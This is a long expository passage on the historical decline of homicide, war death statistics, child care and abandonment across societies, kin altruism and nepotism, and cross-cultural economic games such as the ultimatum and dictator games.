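Before 1500, homicide rates varied widely from town to town but not systematically between large regions. Rates then fell first in England and the Low Countries. Amsterdam's rate fell from about 40 to 20 during the sixteenth century and to about 4 by the end of the seventeenth. Sweden's decline began later but was faster. Much of Italy remained violent until the mid-nineteenth century, and in the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45, compared with less than 4 in Milan.

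### Who stopped killing whom

Most of the decline came from men killing fewer men. Women made up about 7 per cent of victims between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the homicide rate in the places studied was about 30 per 100,000 people a year. They made up 27 per cent in the eighteenth century, when the rate was about 3. The number of male victims per 100,000 people therefore fell from about 28 a year to 2, and the number of female victims from about 2 to just under 1.

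Killings within families also fell much less than others. In thirteenth-century England, the overall homicide rate was 22 per 100,000, and about 5 per cent of homicides were within families. In the 1850s and 1860s, the overall rate was 1 per 100,000, and 55 per cent were within families. The rate of family killings therefore halved, while the rate of all other killings fell more than fortyfold. Eisner warns in the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England's murder hot spots revealed in new 'killer map'* (2025) that medieval records may have missed much domestic violence. But even if they missed four family killings in five, the medieval rate within families would have been only about a quarter of the rate for other killings. Restraint towards relatives seems to have depended less on later institutions than restraint between unrelated men did.

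Many of those men fought in public over an insult. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 per cent of recorded homicides happened in or just outside taverns. The rich fought too, and in one rural district of fourteenth-century England, members of the ruling families committed about a third of the homicides. In northern Europe, the upper classes were later the first to give up violence. Wealthy churchgoers in Amsterdam did so after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. In Sardinia, where the general decline had not yet begun, nobles of the late eighteenth century still killed at the same rate as everyone else, about 37 per 100,000. Courts seldom hanged prominent men, so executions can hardly explain why the upper classes changed most.

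The age and sex of violent offenders barely changed. Over 800 years, women typically made up between 5 and 12 per cent of those recorded for homicide, assault or robbery. Violent offenders in sixteenth-century Douai, in northern France, had an average age of 26.6, close to the average of 28.6 for American homicide offenders in 1999. Young men remained the most likely to kill even as they killed far less often. A shared, evolved readiness to compete, which customs can restrain or encourage, could explain this pattern, though young men's similar social position in all these places might also explain it.

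Early eighteenth-century Stockholm was an exception, with women making up about 45 per cent of those recorded for murder and manslaughter. Many suicidal women there believed that suicide led to hell but that a repentant murderer could reach heaven, so they killed someone else, usually their own child, in order to be executed. In these cases, a religious belief and a legal penalty together overcame parental care.

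### Oxford's students

Medieval Oxford looks like a natural experiment on law enforcement, because its students had legal privileges that other young men lacked. They counted as clerics, who were often immune from prosecution under the common law, according to Brown and Eisner. *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities* (Eisner, Brown and colleagues, 2025) mapped 355 killings from coroners' inquests in fourteenth-century London, York and Oxford. Newser's *Murder Maps Trace Bloodshed Across Medieval England* puts the estimated homicide rate at 100 per 100,000 in Oxford and 20 to 25 in the other two cities, though an earlier estimate for Oxford was 60 to 75.

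Oxford had about 7,000 inhabitants, perhaps 1,500 of them students, so a rate of 100 per 100,000 means seven killings a year. Clerics, most of them probably students, made up 75 per cent of the killers whose background is known. If that share holds for all killings, and each killing had one killer, students killed at a rate of about 350 per 100,000 and everyone else at about 32. The townspeople were therefore only somewhat more violent than Londoners, and students accounted for most of the difference between the two cities.

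But the students differed from other people in more than their legal status. They were all male and mostly aged 14 to 21, lived far from their families, and carried weapons. They belonged to "nations", fraternities based on their home regions, which fought one another in the streets. Men committed over 90 per cent of the killings in all three cities, so an all-male group would have nearly twice the average rate. If the students' youth doubled the rate again, London's rate of about 22 would become about 80. Immunity, weapons, drink and regional feuds would have to explain the remaining fourfold difference, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

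Immunity may also have mattered less than it seems, because only 23 per cent of homicides led to an arrest. A York glove-maker who stabbed a rival also had a good chance of escaping punishment. To isolate the effect of enforcement, historians would need to compare students with apprentices of the same age, or compare Oxford before and after a change in the law.

### Explanations of the decline

The sociologist Norbert Elias published the most influential explanation in 1939, before anyone had assembled these figures. In *The Civilizing Process*, he argued that rulers gradually monopolised force and turned warrior nobles into courtiers, who gained more from restraint than from violence. Trade made people depend on more strangers, which rewarded planning and good manners. People first practised self-control under outside pressure, but it became a habit and spread from the court to other classes.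 The early withdrawal of elites from violence fits this account well.

The state's coercive power explains less of the decline in homicide. Italian cities had up to one policeman for every 145 inhabitants but remained violent. England had few soldiers and a small bureaucracy, and the Low Countries were a loose association of largely independent units, yet both became peaceful early. Eisner concludes that the decline matches the growth of trust in the state better than the growth of its power to punish.

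The historian Randolph Roth found that the homicide rate in colonial New England fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to 7 to 9 over the next four decades, and to about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. The sudden falls coincided with stronger feelings of Protestant and racial solidarity among the colonists, who fought wars against the native inhabitants and the French. They did not coincide with better courts or policing. Parochialism may therefore have helped make the colonists peaceful with one another, as Richerson and Boyd's tribal instincts hypothesis would predict.

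Churches and schools might have taught people self-control without much help from the police. Swedish towns became much less violent after about 1630 with no matching increase in state intervention, while the Lutheran church was preaching about sin and concern for the weak. Protestantism cannot have been essential, because recorded homicide also fell in Catholic Brussels, from about 20 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to 10 in the sixteenth and 4 or 5 in the seventeenth. Catholic reformers, too, promoted church attendance and schooling, so church or school discipline may have helped. In nineteenth-century Italy, homicide was highest where the fewest people could read, but those areas were also poor and rural.

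Commerce was clearly not enough by itself to bring order. Florence and Venice were among the great trading cities of medieval Europe, yet Italian towns had some of the highest homicide rates on record. The Low Countries and England, with their prosperous trade, do fit Adam Smith's view that commerce had brought order to people who had lived in constant conflict.

Changes in the idea of honour may connect several of these causes. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed and killed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family a fine and remained a respectable citizen. During the sixteenth century, courts across continental Europe came to treat such killings as serious crimes. Men presumably cared about their reputations throughout, but a man who risked losing respect by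 ignoring an insult in 1400 could gain respect by doing so in 1800. If so, the institutions could work by changing what earned a good reputation, without having to weaken the evolved concern for it.

### Testing the explanations against rapid changes

Homicide rose sharply in England, Scandinavia and France between the 1580s and the 1610s, then declined. Around 1600, Stockholm and two other towns in the Swedish kingdom had homicide rates of 30 to 60 per 100,000, but these had dropped to around 8 to 10 by the second half of the seventeenth century. Genetic change is far too slow to explain either the rise or the decline, and other causes that work over centuries cannot explain a change within twenty years.

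The twentieth century is harder to explain with Elias's theory. Around 1950, western European homicide rates were at their lowest known level, about 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000 people. *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) describes how they then rose from about 1960 until the early 1990s, mainly because of violence between men in public. They rose even though states, trade and schooling were all expanding and better medicine was saving more of the wounded. Some of Elias's followers call this a decivilising process, but Eisner objects that the term only renames the increase.

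The trend then reversed again. In the United States, the homicide rate fell from 9.8 per 100,000 people in 1991 to 5.5 in 2000, by the FBI's count. Policing, drug markets, drinking habits and ideas about how young men should behave can all change that quickly. Eisner favours an explanation based on changes in shared ideals of how to live, which families, schools and churches pass on. This could explain why countries with different governments had similar trends, but it is hard to test unless researchers measure those ideals separately from the violence.

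Despite these reversals, the slow growth of legitimate states and habits of self-control could explain most of the long decline, with faster causes producing the rises and falls around it. The late twentieth-century rise increased western Europe's annual homicide rate by less than one killing per 100,000 people, while the long decline had lowered it by about thirty.

### Counting deaths in war

Homicide statistics exclude executions and killings by soldiers in war. England's homicide rate averaged only 0.8 per 100,000 between 1900 and 1924, even though that period includes the First World War. A complete account of violence therefore has to include war deaths, and their trend depends on how one counts them.

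The table uses middle estimates from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). The last column divides each toll by the world population and by the length of the conflict.

| Conflict | Deaths | Share of world population | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 19% | 310 |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 680 |
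| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million | 0.9% | 220 |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 3.2% | 530 |

The Second World War killed the most people, the Three Kingdoms wars killed the largest share of humanity, and the An Lushan rebellion had the highest annual death rate. The tolls of the two older wars are very uncertain. Historians long inferred the An Lushan toll from a drop in the Chinese tax census, but part of that drop may reflect a loss of census-takers. If the true toll was a tenth of that estimate, the rebellion's annual death rate would be lower than that of either world war.

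War deaths can be counted in total or per head, and the per-head rate measures an average person's risk of dying in war. Pinker and others use rates to argue that war has declined. Critics reply that the rate can fall because the population has grown, even if just as many people die. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, adds that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would be more violent if Canada's population doubled.

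Group size complicates comparisons between foragers and states in the same way. Oka and colleagues (2017) found that larger societies send a smaller share of their people to fight, and that this holds for both small-scale societies and states. A village can send nearly every able man on a raid, but a country of fifty million needs most of its people to grow food, make weapons and run the railways. Falk and Hildebolt (2017) argued that small societies lose a larger share of their people in war because they are small, not because they are more violent. A lower rate of war deaths in a large state is therefore weak evidence that its citizens are less violent, though it does mean that each of them is less likely to die in a war.

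### Whether large wars have become rarer

Researchers cannot easily tell whether war has declined since 1945, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. In Clauset's data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the median war killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes follow a power law:

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here x is the number of battle deaths and α is about 1.53. The chance that a war causes more than x battle deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars above a threshold ten times as high are only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset calculates that if human heights followed a power law with the same average as real heights, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random could go a long time without meeting a giant,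 and until then would badly underestimate the average.

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts across two thousand years and found that those with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in sixty years is e^(−60/93), or about 52 per cent, so a gap of that length is little evidence that the rate has changed.

Clauset tested the period after 1940 more directly by keeping the dates of the 95 wars and repeatedly assigning each a size drawn at random from the historical record. Only five wars between 1940 and 2003 were among the largest quarter, compared with 19 from 1823 to 1939. The simulations included no trend towards peace, yet 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be statistically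 distinguishable from chance.

These results weaken confident claims that war has declined, but they do not show that it hasn't. A test that needs another century of data could easily miss a moderate change, and Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic one. Cirillo and Taleb present their statistics as contradicting the idea of a long peace, but they concede that the data support neither side.

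### States as organisers of killing

The taxes, records and chains of command that help a state keep order also help it kill. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined how yearly battle deaths rose and fell within wars between 1946 and 2008. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating. Since 1946, wars between states have killed an average of about 93,000 people in battle, compared with 21,000 for civil wars, even though civil wars lasted longer. A likely reason is that governments can keep conscripting soldiers and buying weapons when rebels have run out of both.

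States have also murdered people under their own control. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, using population registers to find victims and railways to transport them. Germany killed more people in an average week between mid-1941 and the end of the war than lived in a forager language group of 15,000. Foragers could massacre a neighbouring camp, but they could not feed an army for years or coordinate thousands of officials who would never meet their victims. A state can therefore greatly increase killing without any increase in its citizens' inborn aggression.

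Recent conflict deaths are high by post-war standards. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, the second-highest total since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. At least 94,700 of these deaths were in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Eight conflicts between states were under way, the most since records began in 1946. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the 2025 total is about 3 deaths per 100,000, far below the rates of the world wars. But *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) finds that the past five years had more battle deaths than the previous twenty, which is a reason not to treat the low numbers of the early 2000s as permanent.

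Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold in a single year, to about 76,500. The main cause was the massacres that took place after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Governments were responsible for almost 5,900 of these deaths, or about 8 per cent. Killing on this scale requires weapons, supplies and a chain of command, all of which other groups can now acquire.

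## Care of children and relatives in historical and family records

Killings within English families fell far less over the centuries than other killings did, but homicide records leave out most of what parents do. They omit babies who died in the care of hired nurses and babies whose parents fed and comforted them every day. A better test of whether kin care survived farming, cities and industry is to compare how foragers raise their children with how later parents treated theirs, including the many parents who gave their children up.

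### How foragers raise children

Anthropologists measure child care by following a child all day and noting who holds, feeds or soothes it. For *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023), researchers followed 18 children under four in the Republic of Congo for 12 hours each. When a child cried, someone nearly always comforted it quickly, and nobody scolded it. *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare suggests that the key to mother and child* (2023) reports that the children received about nine hours of attentive care and physical contact a day from up to 15 people, though a few of them gave most of the care.

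The table adds figures for other foragers that Kramer and Veile (2018) collected or measured themselves for *Infant allocare in traditional societies*. The studies covered different ages and counted different things, so only the large differences mean much.

| People | What researchers measured | Share from people other than the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Efe, central Africa | Care at 18 weeks | 60% |
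| Aka, central Africa | Holding at 1–4 months, in camp | About 50% |
| Savanna Pumé, Venezuela | Direct care of breastfed infants | 49% |
| BaYaka, Republic of Congo | Several kinds of care, ages 0–4 | 40–50% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Holding, ages 0–4 | 31% |
| !Kung, Kalahari | Physical contact, first 20 months | 20–25% |

!Kung mothers did far more of the childcare than Efe mothers, but babies in both groups received a great deal of attention. The University of Cambridge reports that young !Kung infants were in contact with somebody for about 90 per cent of daylight hours. Efe infants of 18 weeks had 14 carers a day, who passed them from one to another eight times an hour. Foragers therefore seem to agree that babies should get a lot of attention but differ over who should give it, partly because of custom. According to *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, Baka women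 in central Africa sometimes breastfeed one another's infants, which is forbidden by custom among the !Xun of southern Africa.

Many of the helpers are not relatives. Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, gave everyone in nine Agta and BaYaka camps a small radio sensor that recorded who came within three metres of whom. Mothers accounted for about a fifth of the time that 49 young children spent close to others. Of the remaining time, relatives accounted for about 70 per cent, including about 30 per cent from siblings, and unrelated campmates accounted for about 30 per cent. The average unrelated campmate accounted for less than 2 per cent, the lowest share of any category, but a child might have more than twenty such campmates, and two or three of them were often heavily involved. People favoured their kin but also helped with unrelated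 children. More than half of the time with helpers was with people under 17. The sensors measured only proximity, so these figures may include time when the person nearby was not looking after the child.

Hrdy calls humans cooperative breeders, a term for species in which others help parents raise their young. Many biologists reserve the term for species in which adults who could breed help others instead, and such adults provided only about 5 per cent of the care time in the camps Chaudhary and colleagues studied. The benefit of this help is also uncertain. Kramer and Veile found that it freed mothers' time, but they detected no effect on infants' weight, the gap between births or the number of surviving children. Their samples were small, and help may have mattered most in bad years, which a short study can miss.

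### Conditional mothers

The forager record also includes infanticide. The demographer Nancy Howell recorded six cases among about 500 !Kung births, typically when a baby was deformed, was a twin, or arrived while an older sibling still needed milk. The Ache of Paraguay sometimes killed orphans. Monkeys and apes rarely abandon their young. As of Hrdy's review, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (2001), nobody had reported a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injuring her own infant.

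Hrdy argues that a human mother cannot raise a child alone, so selection favoured mothers whose commitment depended on their circumstances and on the help they could expect. Tamarins, small monkeys that also share infant care, behave similarly. *Mothers and Others*, published in Natural History, describes a captive colony of cotton-top tamarins in which mothers had a 12 per cent chance of abandoning their young if older offspring were there to help, and a 57 per cent chance if they had no help. Mothers who abandoned their young did so within 72 hours of the birth.

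Devotion and abandonment can both seem to confirm a theory of conditional love, so the theory is testable only if it predicts when each will happen. Abandonment should be concentrated among newborns, before the mother has formed an attachment. It should be more common when she is poor or isolated and less common when she gets help. The largest body of evidence comes from European cities of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

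### Wet-nurses and foundling hospitals

According to police figures that Hrdy cites, women other than the mother nursed 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780. Most of these babies went to wet-nurses in the countryside. Babies whose parents had contracts through the city's Bureau of Wet Nursing had a 60 to 70 per cent chance of survival, compared with about 80 per cent for babies who were breastfed by their mothers or by a nurse living in the family's home. Sending babies away thus led to 10 to 20 extra deaths for every 100 babies, and this was among the luckier babies, whose parents were paying for their care.

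The historians Edward Shorter and Elisabeth Badinter took such figures as evidence that maternal love is a product of culture. Shorter wrote that the mothers did not care. Hrdy replies that most of them belonged to working families who needed the wife's labour to keep a butcher's shop or other business going. Parents who could afford it often chose a safer arrangement, such as a live-in nurse. Hrdy's argument explains the shopkeepers' choices well, but it fits less well with the case of an official's wife near Paris in 1781. Her husband had wanted a son, and the day after she gave birth, their daughter lay in a distant room waiting for the nurse who would take her away.

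Sending babies away could even have increased the number of surviving children. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, so mothers who didn't breastfeed conceived again sooner. Suppose a woman who nursed her own babies had six in fifteen years, and 80 per cent survived, while a woman who sent hers away had ten, and 65 per cent survived. On average, the first would have 4.8 children who survived and 1.2 who died, and the second would have 6.5 who survived and 3.5 who died. The birth numbers are invented, but a disposition could in this way leave more surviving children, as selection favours, and still be much worse for the children.

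Foundling hospitals, which took in abandoned babies, had worse death rates. About 15,000 babies entered the Innocenti in Florence between 1755 and 1773, and two-thirds died before their first birthday. From 1756 to 1760, Parliament funded London's Foundling Hospital on the condition that it accept every baby brought to it. The hospital took in nearly 15,000, and only about 4,400 lived long enough to become apprentices. Perhaps half of all London children at the time died before age five, so the hospital did not cause all of these deaths, but it was still a dangerous place to leave a child.

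Many parents hoped to reclaim their children. Mothers in London left a scrap of cloth or a ribbon to identify the child later, and the hospital's records still contain thousands of these tokens. Between 1741 and 1760, parents reclaimed only 152 of more than 16,000 children. In Milan in the 1840s, about a third of newborns went to the foundling home, many of them from married couples who meant to fetch them once a nurse had weaned them. The city closed the revolving hatch for anonymous deposits in 1868, and abandonment by married couples fell sharply. This suggests that those parents were not indifferent to their children, since indifferent parents would be expected to find another way to get rid of them after the hatch closed.

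In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy describes something closer to an experiment at a Parisian maternity hospital, where nineteenth-century reformers had poor women stay with their newborns and breastfeed them for about a week. The share who then abandoned their babies fell from 24 to 10 per cent. The women were still just as poor when they left, so those days of contact had apparently brought out an attachment that earlier mothers had no chance to form.

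The abandonments in Paris, London and Milan therefore do not show that parental care had disappeared. There was also a mismatch between parents' evolved instincts and their new environment. A forager who left a newborn in the bush knew that it would die, but a Milanese couple could hand theirs to an institution that promised to look after it, and that promise removed the main thing that might have stopped them.

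### Unwanted daughters

Poverty and lack of help cannot explain why rich families killed girls. James Lee and colleagues estimated from genealogies that the imperial lineage of Qing China, which the state supported, killed about a tenth of its newborn daughters. Some evolutionary anthropologists argue that sons of powerful families could have many children by several wives, so families that preferred sons could have had more descendants. But ordinary Chinese farmers also strongly preferred sons, and their sons often could not find a wife.

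Ultrasound later allowed parents to choose a child's sex before birth, through abortion. Normally about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. South Korea's ratio reached about 116 in 1990, and China's was close to 120 in the early 2000s. Chao and colleagues (2019) estimated that sex selection had prevented about 23 million female births worldwide since 1970. Birth statistics cannot settle the moral dispute over whether abortion counts as harm to a child, but they do measure how much less some parents wanted a daughter than a son.

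South Korea's sex ratio at birth was back near normal by about 2007. Women had entered paid work, parents relied less on sons in old age, and the country was abolishing a law that made men the heads of families. The ratio changed too fast for the cause to be genetic. Parents remained willing to invest in children throughout, but inheritance rules and pensions determined which children they wanted.

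### Step-parents

If parental feeling evolved to favour one's own offspring, step-parents should on average feel it less strongly. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson tested this with homicide records. They estimated that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat to death about 320 of every million children under five who lived with them each year, while genetic fathers beat to death fewer than 3 per million. Even the higher rate is only about 1 child in 3,100 a year. Daly and Wilson saw the killings as rare, extreme results of a much more common lack of affection, and did not argue that selection favoured killing stepchildren.

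Temrin and colleagues (2000) found no extra risk to stepchildren in Swedish homicides from 1975 to 1995. Daly and Wilson pointed out that most children killed by parents are very young, while stepchildren tend to be older, because it takes time for parents to separate and find new partners. Comparing children of all ages together can therefore hide the danger to the youngest stepchildren. When Daly and Wilson compared only young children, they found that Swedish step-parents killed at about eight times the rate of genetic parents.

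Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019) re-examined the British evidence, for which Daly and Wilson had also reported that stepchildren's homicide risk was more than 100 times that of genetic children. With newer data, the ratio for young children was about 16. It fell to about 6 after adjusting for the fathers' ages, since young men are more violent and stepfathers of small children are often young. Above the age of four, stepchildren were in no more danger than other children. Part of the disagreement is about how to count stepfathers. Police files may describe a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather when a household survey does not, and if a survey omits half of all stepfathers, their apparent homicide rate doubles.

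A sixfold difference is still large, but relatedness may not explain all of it. Men who move in with a baby's mother may differ from other fathers in criminal record, drinking or income. The safest conclusion is that small children face a higher risk from stepfathers, that the early estimates greatly exaggerated this risk, and that weaker parental feeling probably explains some of the remaining difference.

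### Pain for money

Family records cannot separate kinship from everything that usually comes with it, such as shared homes and years of exchanged favours. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tried to do so with an exercise from ski training. Volunteers held a sitting position against a wall, without a chair, for as long as they could bear. The longer they held it, the more money went to a person the researchers had named beforehand, who did not live with the volunteer. Each volunteer repeated the exercise on different days for recipients who differed in how closely they were related to the volunteer.

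In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position. They held it longest for themselves, less long for a parent or sibling, and still less for relatives such as aunts and grandparents. They held it at least as long for cousins as for aunts and grandparents, and the men held it longer for cousins. In the second experiment, 40 London students earned 70 pence per 20 seconds, and the recipients included a best friend and a children's charity. The students again made less effort for more distant relatives, but they held the position about as long for parents and siblings as for themselves.

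Hamilton's rule does not require the time students hold the position to be exactly proportional to relatedness. Suppose a student weighs a relative's gain by relatedness. The 40 pence earned by another 20 seconds is then worth 20 pence to her if it goes to a sibling and 5 pence if it goes to a cousin, and she should stop when the pain of those 20 seconds outweighs that value. Because the pain increases steeply after about 100 seconds, she might stop at nearly the same time for both, even though she values the sibling's gain four times as highly.

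Zulu volunteers in South Africa also favoured closer relatives, though again the pattern was not perfectly regular. Zulu kinship terms divide relatives differently from English ones, for example by distinguishing a mother's sister from a father's sister, so the preference is unlikely to come from English family vocabulary. However, both societies teach duties to close family, and the stakes were small, with three minutes of pain earning an Oxford student's brother £3.60.

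Feelings of closeness seem to be a large part of why people favour closer relatives. Medical Xpress (2011) reports a later Oxford experiment in which people would suffer more pain for closer friends, much as they had for closer relatives. In *Going That Extra Mile*, Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013) studied how far people travel to visit relatives. Emotional closeness accounted for the effect of relatedness among distant relatives, but people travelled further to see parents, children and siblings even after the researchers allowed for closeness.

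### Smaller families and more time

Parents in rich countries now spend more time on each child than their grandparents did. Dotti Sani and Treas (2016) compared time diaries from 11 Western countries and found that mothers' child care rose from 54 minutes a day in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and fathers' from 16 minutes to 59. Families also became smaller, so the increase per child was even greater. Parents with more education spent the most time, although their time was worth more in wages. Parents would not be expected to spend so much of their new leisure on their children if they were disposed to care for them only in response to hardship. Competition over schools and careers may be part of the reason for the increase.

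These minutes cannot be compared directly with the BaYaka's nine hours, because diaries usually record care only when it is a parent's main activity. But the number of carers has clearly fallen. English nurseries may have one adult for three children under two, while a forager camp can have more than ten possible carers for each small child. The anthropologist Nikhil Chaudhary suspects a mismatch that harms mothers and children, but cautions that much of human psychology evolved to be flexible. An American study of 1,364 children, which Natural History describes, partly supports the point about flexibility. How sensitively mothers and paid carers responded to a baby predicted its later behaviour better than the hours it spent away from its mother did.

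Relatives outside the household are also becoming scarcer. Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) calculated that a 65-year-old woman had an average of 41 living relatives in 1950 and will have about 25 in 2095. A fall in help between cousins would therefore be weak evidence that people had become less willing to help.

Adoption tests whether parental care requires a genetic tie. In the Pacific islands, where families often adopt, the anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that adopters usually took in the children of close relatives, as kin selection predicts. In modern states, many adopters raise the children of strangers. The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) found that American couples gave adopted children at least as much money, time and attention as other couples gave their genetic children. Adopters are not typical adults, because agencies select them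 and they wanted a child enough to go through the process. They also differ from many stepfathers in that they chose the child and often cared for it from infancy. Under those conditions, people can evidently be fully devoted parents to children who don't share their genes.

### Nepotism

Hamilton's rule weighs the giver's loss from a favour against the relative's gain, but it has no term for losses to strangers. When an official gives a post to his nephew instead of a better candidate, he harms that candidate and everyone the nephew then serves badly. The loyalty that leads people to feed a nephew in a famine can therefore also make a court or a tax office worse.

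The word "nepotism" comes from the Italian *nipote* (nephew) and first referred to popes favouring their relatives. Popes could have no legitimate children after ordination, but many still wanted to favour their families, and for centuries they made nephews cardinals and enriched them from church funds. Innocent XII forbade most of this in 1692.

Modern records allow more exact measurement. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017) used surnames to identify politicians' relatives in data on some 20 million people in the Philippines. They compared relatives of current office-holders with relatives of candidates who would win only at the next election, so that both groups came from politically successful families. Those with a relative already in office were more likely to have well-paid jobs. In Denmark, Bennedsen and colleagues (2007) found that when a family member replaced a departing chief executive,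 the company's profitability fell by at least four percentage points relative to companies that hired an outsider. Family succession was more likely when the departing executive's first child was a boy, which is a matter of chance, so they used the child's sex to estimate the effect of the succession itself. By choosing relatives, owners often harmed their own fortunes as well as their employees' prospects.

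Chinese emperors tried a harsher remedy than Innocent's. They gave palace posts to eunuchs, who could not father heirs to favour. Under the Han dynasty, powerful eunuchs found government jobs for their brothers and nephews instead, and from the year 135 the court let them pass their noble titles to adopted sons.

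## Economic games and child studies in different societies

Family records and court rolls mostly concern people who knew one another. To study how people treat strangers, economists use anonymous one-off games played for real money. Anthropologists have taken these games to foragers, herders and farmers, and psychologists have adapted them for children.

### How the games work

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much to give to another player. The first player keeps the rest, and the game ends. A purely selfish player would give nothing.

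In the ultimatum game, which the Swedish twins played, the second player can refuse the proposer's offer. If he turns down $3 out of $10, he loses the $3 and the proposer loses the other $7. A selfish second player would accept any amount above zero, so a proposer who expected selfishness would offer as little as possible.

Suppose four players in a public goods game have $10 each. The experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps his money while the others contribute theirs, he ends up with $25 and they get $15 each. Each dollar contributed brings the contributor only 50 cents back, so selfish players would contribute nothing and end up with $10 each.

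The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to the dictator game. If the first player has $100 and gives $10 to the second, an onlooker with $50 can pay $10 to make the first player lose $30. A selfish onlooker would never pay, but one who does leaves the three with $60, $10 and $40.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first large comparison beyond universities. Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, for stakes worth one or two days' wages. Students in industrial countries offer about 44 per cent of the stake on average, and most often half. The table gives results for some of the societies. It omits refusals in the Indonesian village of Lamalera, where the researchers made up some low offers to see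 how people would respond.

| People | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Farming forest plots | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania, small camps | Foraging | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Farming forest plots, foraging | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania, large camp | Foraging | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Farming forest plots, foraging | 43% | 8 of 30 |
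| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Ache, Paraguay | Foraging | 51% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting | 58% | – |

No society behaved as purely selfish players would, since even the lowest average offer was about a quarter of the stake. Societies also differed from one another far more than groups of students in different countries do.

Selfish proposers in the ultimatum game will also offer something if they fear a refusal, so an offer is not necessarily generous. Hadza proposers came close to the offers that would have earned them the most money, given how often other Hadza refused low ones. But fear of refusal cannot explain the offers made by the Tsimane and the Ache, who offered 37 and 51 per cent of the stake although no one in either group refused an offer.

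Henrich and colleagues think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. The Orma called the public goods game *harambee*, their word for village collections to build a school or a road, and contributed 58 per cent of their money. The Machiguenga, who seldom cooperate outside the family, contributed 22 per cent. In New Guinea, the Au and the neighbouring Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. In both groups, a large gift leaves the recipient indebted to the giver and in a lower position.

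Ache hunters often leave their kill at the edge of camp and claim to have caught nothing, and others find the meat and share it out. Many Hadza hunters try to avoid sharing meat but share it because they fear gossip and exclusion. Both peoples are foragers, so foraging alone does not explain generosity in the games. Differences in how much people gained from working together outside the family and how much they traded accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

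### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich led a second round with better measures, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). The researchers tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, including five from the first round, with a stake of one day's local wage. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the stake.

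The team measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. In the dictator game, each additional percentage point went with a gift 0.17 points larger, so the model predicts that a community that buys 80 per cent of its calories will give about 10 points more than one that buys 20 per cent. Followers of Islam or Christianity gave about 6 points more than others. The model predicts a difference of about 23 points between a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion and one that buys no food and follows a local religion, which is roughly the gap between the most and least generous populations.

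Larger communities punished more. The model predicts that the most common response in a community of 50 people is to punish no gift, not even one of zero, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any gift below half. Henrich's team attributes this to the limits of gossip. In a camp, everyone soon hears who is selfish and can refuse to help them, but people in a town need another way to enforce a rule.

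The team presents these results as evidence against the mismatch account of cooperation. If feelings that evolved in small groups were enough to explain fairness to strangers, people in small communities should have been as fair to strangers as anyone else, but they were less fair. This is a strong objection to the account as an explanation of the differences between societies, but it does not explain why even the least generous population gave a quarter of a day's wage to a stranger. An evolved disposition could account for that minimum, and norms could account for what people give beyond it, although the minimum may also reflect local rules about sharing.

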